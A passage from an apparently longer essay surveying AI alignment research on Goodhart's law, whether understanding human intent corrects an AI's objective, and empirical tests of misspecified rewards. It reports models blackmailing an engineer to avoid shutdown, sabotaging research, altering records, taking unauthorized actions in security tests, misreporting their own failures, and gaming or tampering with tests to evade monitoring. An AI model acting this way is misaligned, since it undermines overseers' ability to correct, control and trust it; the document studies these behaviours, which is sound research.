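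The model also assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the designer's preferences are fixed. Real designers know more about the world than this assumption allows, and they can concentrate on outcomes that their system might plausibly cause. For instance, an engineer who has seen an AI model edit its own tests can write a rule against it.

Finally, the designer specifies the proxy once and never corrects it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the best approach, since an agent could get feedback as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its surroundings what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on revising the proxy also support correcting it. However, *Extinction Risks from AI* warns that constant feedback can itself become a target. An AI continually trained on people's approval is in effect maximizing that approval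 over the long run, and it might do so by deceiving them. Correction is therefore most reliable while people can still judge what the AI has done.

These assumptions limit how far the theorem supports the optimization reading. It gives good reason to think that a fixed, outcome-based objective with too little information in it becomes more dangerous as the agent learns more, but it does not show that real AI systems will have such an objective.

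### When large errors are common

Another group of results concerns choosing among many options with an imperfect measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. They then ask what happens to $G$ when someone keeps only the options with the highest $M$. The answer depends on how common very large errors are.

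If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. The highest-scoring options are still better than the rest, although the measure gradually becomes less able to rank them against each other. If errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, very large ones are much more common. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors do not, selecting more strictly by score produces better options at first. Eventually the selected options are no better on average than ones picked at random, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error.

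China's record harvest claims, such as 130,000 jin per mu, showed who had exaggerated most, not which field was best.

But a return to the average is not a disaster. For selection to do worse than a random choice, the error must be related to the goal in some way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the heaviest tails for the worst options. The error still averages zero at every value of the goal, yet the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

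El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best algorithm scores 56,539 on the true goal, while the one the measure ranks first scores 986. They do not consider the simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate highly with the true goal across all options and still rank a very bad option first.

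*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds a similar division for language models. Developers often train these models on a reward learned from human judgments, with a penalty for straying from the original model. If the reward's errors have a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original and being no more useful than it. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of real usefulness, usefulness can grow without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. But they warn that the independence assumption probably fails in practice and that future rewards might have heavier tails.

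In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, pursuing the measure still improves the goal. In another case, where large errors occur with low values of the goal, pursuing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so the weight of the tail alone cannot predict the harm.

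The planner that wants only grain does harm even without unlucky errors. Each unit of grain it adds directly reduces health, so from the start the true value falls as the measure rises.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this kind of work that the harmful case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow. They add that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems. Their claim about the breaking point is the stronger one, because good early results in the recommendation examples gave no warning of the decline. The mathematics includes both harmless and harmful cases but does not show how often each occurs in practice, so it does not establish that harm is the default.

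### The extinction-level version

None of these results is about human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* separates two versions of the claim that extreme optimization would cause it. The weak version is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to extinction. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization that takes and how the amount depends on the goal. Someone could accept the weak version and still think the danger is small, because real systems may never be powerful enough to optimize that much.

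The paper sets out a representative argument for the weak version without endorsing it:

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their environment. The agent might also kill people to stop them from interfering.
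4. Restrictions would not hold a sufficiently powerful agent.

The paper illustrates the last step with a hypothetical robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

The premise about restrictions depends most on the word "sufficiently". The premise concerns an agent that, unlike the Soviet and Chinese governments, would not need the people it harmed.

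The paper also lists conditions that a mathematical model must meet to test this argument. The things people care about cannot be basic ingredients of the model, because then they would be easy to define. The agent must be able to take apart or modify almost anything, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The model must allow at least one way around restrictions, and its designer must be trying to describe the real world reasonably accurately.

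The grain example does not meet these conditions, because health is just a number labelled "health" and the planner has only one kind of action. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also takes the attributes that people value as given, and Marklund and colleagues represent outcomes as items in an abstract list. Such models can show that a wrong objective may destroy a great deal of value, but they cannot represent how an agent would physically cause extinction or what might stop it.

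A model that met all the conditions might be too complicated for anyone to solve. The alternative, experimenting with increasingly powerful AI, would be dangerous if the claim is true. The paper therefore suggests that the risk could be real yet undetectable by current scientific methods. A developer deciding whether to train a more powerful system would need a quantitative estimate of the risk, and nobody has yet derived one from a model that meets these conditions.

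## Whether understanding people's intentions corrects an AI's objective

The models in the previous section keep the agent's objective fixed as it learns. Many optimists reject this assumption. They argue that an AI that understood the world would also understand people, including what they meant by their instructions, and would correct a badly worded goal as a sensible employee does. If so, making the world model $M$ more accurate would also correct the objective $U$, and the main conceptual premise of the optimization reading would be false.

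### Too clever to misunderstand

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker discusses stories in which an AI floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam, or puts everyone on a dopamine drip because someone told it to make people happy. He thinks these stories refute themselves. They assume that designers could build an all-powerful AI but would give it control without testing it. They also assume that the AI is "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it blunders over a simple request. Pinker argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so engineers could not build an intelligent AI and forget to include them.

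This is a good argument against expecting an AI to do harm through misunderstanding. A system that couldn't tell what people wanted from a dam would fail at thousands of easier tasks first, and its designers would probably notice.

But earlier in the same essay, Pinker argues that goals are separate from intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, it need not want what its designers meant. Pinker could answer that designers will give the AI several goals, including respect for people's intentions, and that its intelligence will balance them. That is reasonable, but the good outcome then depends on the designers succeeding in giving it those goals.

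The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell avoids this difficulty by denying that goals and intelligence are separate. She criticizes an example from Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, in which a climate-control system restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating people. In a public debate on AI risk, she called this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", the mistake of imagining a machine that surpasses humans in every respect but cannot understand why they asked it to fix the climate.

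Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expects that a generally intelligent AI would develop its objectives along with the rest of its mind, by growing up in human society, and that common sense would temper how it pursued them. She acknowledges that she cannot prove this. In a later Quanta Magazine essay, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she adds that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert a goal.

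Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, who get their intelligence and many of their values from the same evolution and upbringing, so it can't show whether intelligence requires those values. Even people who grow up in the same culture and have plenty of common sense end up wanting very different things.

Mitchell has sometimes made this a point about what "intelligent" means. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a machine that ignored what we really meant would not deserve to be called truly intelligent. Such a machine might still be very powerful.

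### Loosemore's contradiction

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) tries to show that the frightening AI scenarios are logically incoherent. He discusses an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, in which programmers tell an AI to maximize human happiness and it decides to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting in jars.

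Suppose the programmers protest. The AI knows that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it had to cut short its search for plans. Any of its conclusions could therefore be mistaken, and the protests are strong evidence that this one is. If it carries on, it acts as though its reasoning could not fail, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He concludes that a coherent superintelligence could not tolerate the contradiction between this doctrine and what it knows about its own fallibility, and would redesign itself to take more context into account.

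In a later discussion, he gave the example of a gardening AI that sets out to pick strawberries and becomes certain it should use a flamethrower, even though it can predict that the kitchen will get charcoal.

The strawberry example is convincing because the AI wants strawberries, and charcoal is a failure by that standard. The people in jars are a failure only if the AI's objective is what the programmers meant. Suppose that its plan is worth 100 if they meant it and −1,000 if they did not. An AI that wants to do what they meant, and is 95% sure that this is it, expects

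$$0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 1000 = 45,$$

so it goes ahead. If the protests reduce its confidence to 1%, it expects −989 and stops.

Now suppose that the AI's objective is the score from a program that detects happiness, and that the program gives people in jars a score of 100. The AI learns a great deal about the programmers from their protests but nothing new about the score, so it still expects 100. It can believe everything the programmers tell it, admit that it is fallible, and continue with its plan without contradicting itself.

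Loosemore proposes "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with the programmers' stated intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, had considered a similar idea and objected that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that must check with people before acting would rewire their brains without checking first. Loosemore seems right if every plan must pass the check before the AI acts on it, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies if the check is just another quantity to maximize.

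Loosemore also argues that the scenarios assume an AI that reasons by formal logic from explicitly coded goals. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints act together, and points out that humans, the only general intelligences in existence, work this way. Modern neural networks are more like these systems than like the logical kind. No single faulty line of code can ruin such a system, but its designers also can't find out its goals by reading its code.

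### Knowing what people meant and aiming at it

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger accept that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, possibly better than the makers themselves did. Their reply to the optimists, usually summarized as "the genie knows but doesn't care," is that this knowledge belongs to $M$ and acquiring it does not change $U$.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a comparison that MIRI made between humans and an AI that understands people's intentions. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the process that shaped their desires, but their desires stay the same.

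The local officials who inflated harvest reports during the Great Leap are a simpler example. They knew their figures were false, so more knowledge would not have made them report honestly.

Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply give an AI the objective of doing what people mean, because they have to write that objective before the AI is clever enough to understand it. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how to build its first version. If they get the objective slightly wrong, the AI may later understand their mistake perfectly and have no reason to correct it.

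The reply shows that understanding people's intentions doesn't by itself correct an AI's objective, but not that designers will fail to connect the objective to that understanding. Much of its pessimism about this comes from assuming that designers must set the goals first.

### Language models learn the concepts first

Developers of language models work in the opposite order. They first train a model to predict an enormous amount of human text, from which it learns how people use words such as "fair" and "harm". When they later train it to behave as an assistant, it already has the concepts they want it to act on.

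Barnett thinks GPT-4's grasp of people's intentions should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He separates three achievements: an AI that understands human values, a usable function that tells people how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about the result. He thinks MIRI expected both the second and the third to be hard. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that gets someone's mother out of a burning building by throwing her out. Nate Soares, also at MIRI, had used the example of the magic broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 generally followed the intended meaning of such requests, and people could ask it whether an outcome was good. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

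Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. The hard part, he said, is getting human values into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help but would not solve the main problem. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of it into the system's preferences by an unreliable method.

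Other participants replied that designers may no longer need to transfer so much. If a model distinguishes a million concepts, picking out one of them takes only

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 20 \text{ bits}.$$

In the earlier result on fixed objectives, one worked example needed at least 4 million bits. That is compatible with the 20-bit figure because the model has already learned most of the information about people's wants from human text, and the 20 bits are only needed to locate it.

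A critic of Barnett objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision and could not keep up with a fast AI, while a language model's concepts are part of the system that makes the plans. But the critic is right that a short instruction helps only if training makes the AI follow it.

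Training may also pick out a neighbouring concept. Suppose developers want a model to do what benefits users, and that this differs from what users approve of in one case out of 10,000. The probability that 10,000 training examples include no such case is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

Even if a case does appear, people who rate the model's answers will tend to reward the answer they approve of, so more ratings would strengthen the wrong concept.

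Barnett also suggests that a future model's judgments could serve as an adequate "human value function". This seems plausible for ordinary outcomes, but a powerful optimizer that searched for the highest-rated outcomes could run into the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

### A partial defence of Mitchell

Herd (2023), in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, agrees with MIRI that understanding what people want does not make an AI want it. But he thinks Mitchell's intuition is partly right, because designers can use the AI's understanding to set its goals, which he says alignment researchers had overlooked.

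He gives three examples. Training on human ratings already works this way, because the model generalizes from a limited set of ratings to a complicated set of preferences. Designers could also build an agent around a language model and state its goals in ordinary language. He takes the third method from the researcher Steve Byrnes. Designers would get a partly trained AI to think about a concept such as human flourishing, record which of its internal units become active, and set the part that evaluates plans to value that pattern.

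All this requires a stage at which the AI understands enough to help set its goals but cannot yet resist having them set. Early writers on AI risk often expected progress to be too sudden for anyone to stop at that stage. Herd argues that deep networks, at least below human level, learn predictably enough for developers to pause there.

He expects the result to be only a loose alignment that holds in situations similar to those in training. He leaves open the separate problem of whether it would survive further learning, self-modification or unfamiliar circumstances.

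One participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay asked how anyone could know that a language model predicts human preferences without having them. Another answered that current models do care about people's preferences, but perhaps not robustly. To care robustly, a model would have to have no conflicting aims, generalize correctly to new situations, and keep the same aims under much stronger optimization. Asking whether a model meets these conditions is more useful than asking whether it "really" cares, and experiments can partly answer the first question.

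### Training with reasons

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would stop this. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two Anthropic models that had finished their initial training before the dilemmas became public.

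They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. When Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it seemed to treat the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behave as AIs do in fiction. In one test it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The table gives the average rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime after different kinds of training. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.

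| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right behavior had a surprisingly small effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for that behavior worked much better. Training on advice worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text, although the advice consisted only of conversations in which a user had the dilemma and the AI only answered. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of alignment tests.

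Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this advice itself, then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting, misbehavior was 19%, close to the 22% with no extra training. So even before this training, the model could write the text that trained it to pass nearly all the tests.

Bensinger and Yudkowsky are right that having the knowledge was not enough, because Claude could explain good conduct and still blackmail people. But Herd is right that training can use such knowledge, and it took little text to do so. The experiment doesn't prove that the reasons themselves made the difference, since the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too.

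Teaching the constitution directly also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about it and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not describe the dilemmas in the tests, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related study by Anthropic researchers, found that teaching models to understand a written specification of their behavior improved how they generalized from later alignment training.

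### Where the training does not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on imitations of the tests could hide a problem, because it lowered the test scores for misbehavior without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

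Later that year, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging view from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The earlier results are compatible with this, because they compared many kinds of training and singled out the ones that carried over best. But they came from simulated tests, while Lindsey's team was also investigating models' attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

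After Anthropic had made progress on reducing blackmail, other researchers at the company searched a wider range of simulated workplaces. They found agents altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript.

Training a model on a constitution can make some behavior worse, even when the constitution's rules are grounded in values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports experiments on gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. The original model gave subtly misaligned answers 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning on a constitution, the rate was 15% for a version with assigned rules, 32.5% for one with bare rules and 40.5% for one whose rules were grounded in values. None of the versions showed the most blatant kind of misalignment, and the totals include some politically sensitive answers, so the increase may overstate the harm.

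Some misbehavior may come from not thinking a situation through, which would fit the incompetence reading. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, graded how fully models reasoned about what they were doing. When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models misbehaved, their reasoning was more often partial than full. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved with full reasoning in 5.6% of results and with partial reasoning in 1.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned fully and behaved well 99.5% of the time. More thought might therefore help some models, but it would not have prevented most of Sonnet 4.5's failures.

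Goals can also distort an AI's reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company had removed some safeguards for the tests, and it blames poor operational security as well as the models. But it identifies two alignment problems: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning". The optimists expect better beliefs to improve an AI's aims, whereas in motivated reasoning the aims influence what the AI concludes.

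Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. One reason for concern is that a model's aims may become harder to identify. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. A model that knowingly games a test may leave no trace of this in what it writes, so Lindsey's team is developing ways to detect it from the model's internal activity.

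## What tests of AI systems show about errors and gamed measures

Each reading depends on a premise about AI that researchers can test on existing models. The incompetence reading assumes that capable AI will hold accurate beliefs, while the optimization reading assumes that it will have wrong objectives and pursue them well. The second premise is harder to test, but researchers can at least check whether more capable models exploit faulty measures more than weaker ones do.

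### Mistakes on easy questions and in real work

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so current models can reach true conclusions about very hard subjects, but they are less dependable on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times.

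The five best models got 96 to 98% of the answers right on a single try. When each had to be right on all four variants in all four tries, they averaged 85.8%. One of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could solve at its best and what it solved every time.

The best models' errors are neither fixed false beliefs nor pure chance. Passing a family takes 16 correct answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, and whose errors were independent of each other, would pass only

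$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$$

of the families. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must bunch together in certain families. But the same models scored 100% when the test counted their best result in four tries, so they could find the right answers in those families too. Mao's belief about sparrows was different, because asking him four times would have produced the same answer.

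Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Most of the failures (73%) were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. Such failures would matter to a planner that estimated harvests from photographs, but they are very different from a mistaken theory of how wheat grows.

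Tests of judgement in real work are a better comparison with planning. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks like data analysis than at open-ended ones.

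While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, even though it had all the information it needed to see that its own setup was at fault. More knowledge about language models would probably not have prevented this mistake, since GPT-6 Astra presumably knew what an output limit does.

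A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is worrying if they are supposed to notice their own errors.

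Models can also be wrong about their own success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. According to the summary's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

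All these scores are likely to rise. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects well enough that a paying client would accept the work. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index appeared, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The increase is partly due to better software around the model. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

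The premise that capable AI holds accurate beliefs is already true for many subjects and will probably become true for more. It is weaker when the AI has to judge whether its own method worked, which is also where the Soviet vernalization campaign went wrong. Two models with nearly the same overall capability can differ a lot in how well they do this, so general test scores aren't enough to show how well an AI would judge the results of its own plan.

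### Scattered errors or a steady wrong goal

An AI that makes mistakes might do something different each time, or it might consistently do the same wrong thing. Only the consistent errors look like those of an optimizer with a bad objective. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of current models' error is of each kind.

They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

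$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the correct answer, and variance is how much its behavior differs between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures are entirely inconsistent.

A simple case helps to interpret this number. Suppose a model scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that it fails in a fraction $q$ of its attempts at a task. Its total error is $q$, of which $q^2$ is bias and $q(1-q)$ is variance, so its error-incoherence is

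$$\frac{q(1-q)}{q} = 1 - q.$$

A model that always fails the task scores 0. A model that fails one time in five scores 0.8.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In every setting, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty might have explained this, since harder questions take more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median reasoning were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

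Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The study also trained small models from scratch to imitate an optimizer, which took repeated steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. With larger models, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the right goal than at pursuing it consistently over many steps. This is the closest the study comes to testing the optimization reading, and the result counts somewhat against it, because a planner that can't pursue a goal consistently can't push a bad objective very far.

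Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. There are at least two reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

First, the variation between attempts is weak evidence about what happens within one. An agent that steals money in 1% of its runs and behaves well in the rest has an error-incoherence of 0.99 by the formula above, yet in each theft it might be carefully pursuing a goal over hundreds of steps. In this simple case, the measure also rises automatically as failures become rarer. This rise can't explain the result about longer reasoning, because the two groups of attempts had similar accuracy, but it makes a high score less reassuring than it seems.

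Second, the tasks had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the measures they used were sound. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first part is how far the model departs from the objective its developers trained it on, and the second is how far that objective departs from what they wanted. More capable models should reduce the first part and the variance, but not the second part. Hägele and colleagues therefore worry that the second part would come to dominate where developers have trained a model on the wrong thing. In the Soviet whaling fleets, nearly all the damage was of this second kind.

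The study therefore supports optimism about AI systems trained on a good measure, but gives a reason for more concern about other systems. It tested models from 2025, and later models handle much longer tasks, so they may lose their way more or less often.

### What happens as optimization increases

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early test of whether capability makes a faulty measure more dangerous. They trained AI agents on nine faulty rewards across four simulated settings, including road traffic, epidemic response and control of a patient's blood sugar. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the network size or training length. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true goal.

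In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joins a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Suppose ten cars can all merge and travel at 25 metres per second. If one car instead waits on the side road forever so that the other nine can travel at 30, the average rises to 27. Agents with larger neural networks learned to block the side road, while those with small networks did not.

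Some of these changes were abrupt. An agent's behavior could seem acceptable at every size tested and then become much worse once the agent was capable enough to find the exploit. Acceptable behavior in weaker agents therefore did not reliably predict how a more capable one would behave.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* extended this kind of test to language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not ask people to judge millions of answers, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgements, then optimized language models to score well on these imperfect copies.

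They measured optimization by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original ones, the distance is $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. They tried two methods. Best-of-$n$ writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The true reward, measured from the starting point, followed

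$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the flaws in the measure reduce it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the score on the imperfect measure keeps growing.

The table shows the best-of-$n$ curve for the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

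| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers. The decline after the peak is slow, and even choosing among a billion answers is better than no optimization. With other values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, or with methods that search more efficiently, the decline could come sooner.

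Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the size of both the reward model and the language model. Larger reward models copied the gold reward more closely and allowed it to reach a higher peak. A larger language model gained less from optimization, perhaps because it started from better answers, but it did not overoptimize more, since its gold reward peaked at about the same distance as the smaller model's.

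The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the traffic result. The larger language model had only about five times as many parameters as the smaller one, and both could only write answers. The more capable traffic agents could find a plan that weaker ones could not. Greater capability probably makes a faulty measure more dangerous mainly when it allows new ways to exploit the measure, and a modest increase in size may not do that.

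A 2026 study of these curves asks how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, point out that the earlier work varied the amount of feedback without finding an explicit law for it. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and people have compared $M$ pairs of answers. If $p$ is the fraction of all answers relevant to a given question, and $K$ is the largest divergence that the developers allow, the average gain in true quality is at most

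$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When $K$ is small, more optimization helps. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the feedback contains no more information to exploit, so further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization.

Because of the logarithm, raising the ceiling substantially takes a very large amount of extra feedback. Suppose one answer in a thousand is relevant and people have made 300,000 comparisons. The feedback then allows a gain of at most $3.6\,\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by about 17%, to $4.2\,\sigma$. Doubling the original ceiling would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

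Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's shape with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and much smaller models as imperfect copies of it. The square root of the logarithm fitted the results closely, with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99%, and it held for noisy feedback and different model sizes. Their theory describes how much an optimizer can gain, but not how much damage it does by optimizing too far.

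On the optimization reading, developers who increase optimization much faster than feedback should expect to reach the point where the measure stops helping. The theorem on competence and catastrophe has a similar structure, but these experiments measured the quality of written answers, and the worst result was a bad answer.

### A model that did not need to be clever

Some faulty measures are so easy to exploit that capability hardly matters. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer legal questions. Their reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, not on whether the answer was correct.

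The reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50%, the same as guessing, to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped answering. The share of its responses that ended with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but it gave only about 35 answers.

The cause may simply be the length limit. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, but the system cut off every response at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. As responses grew to that limit, the final line with the answer no longer fitted. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just ran out of space. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which.

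Under either explanation, the model could have produced this result without understanding its designers or planning. The nail factory in the old Soviet story is similar, because anyone could see how to fill a quota in tons. A designer who read a few of the responses would also have noticed the problem immediately. Such failures are common enough to be a nuisance, but they are weak evidence about a very capable optimizer, whose exploits would be harder to see.

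### How often models game their tests

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. It describes four levels: exaggerating features that raters like, such as length or flattery; reaching a right answer through fabricated reasoning; exploiting the weaknesses of whatever judges the model; and tampering with the tests or records themselves. The later levels take more ability. But the survey presents its explanation of why hacking gets worse as a hypothesis, and the measured rates do not rise steadily.

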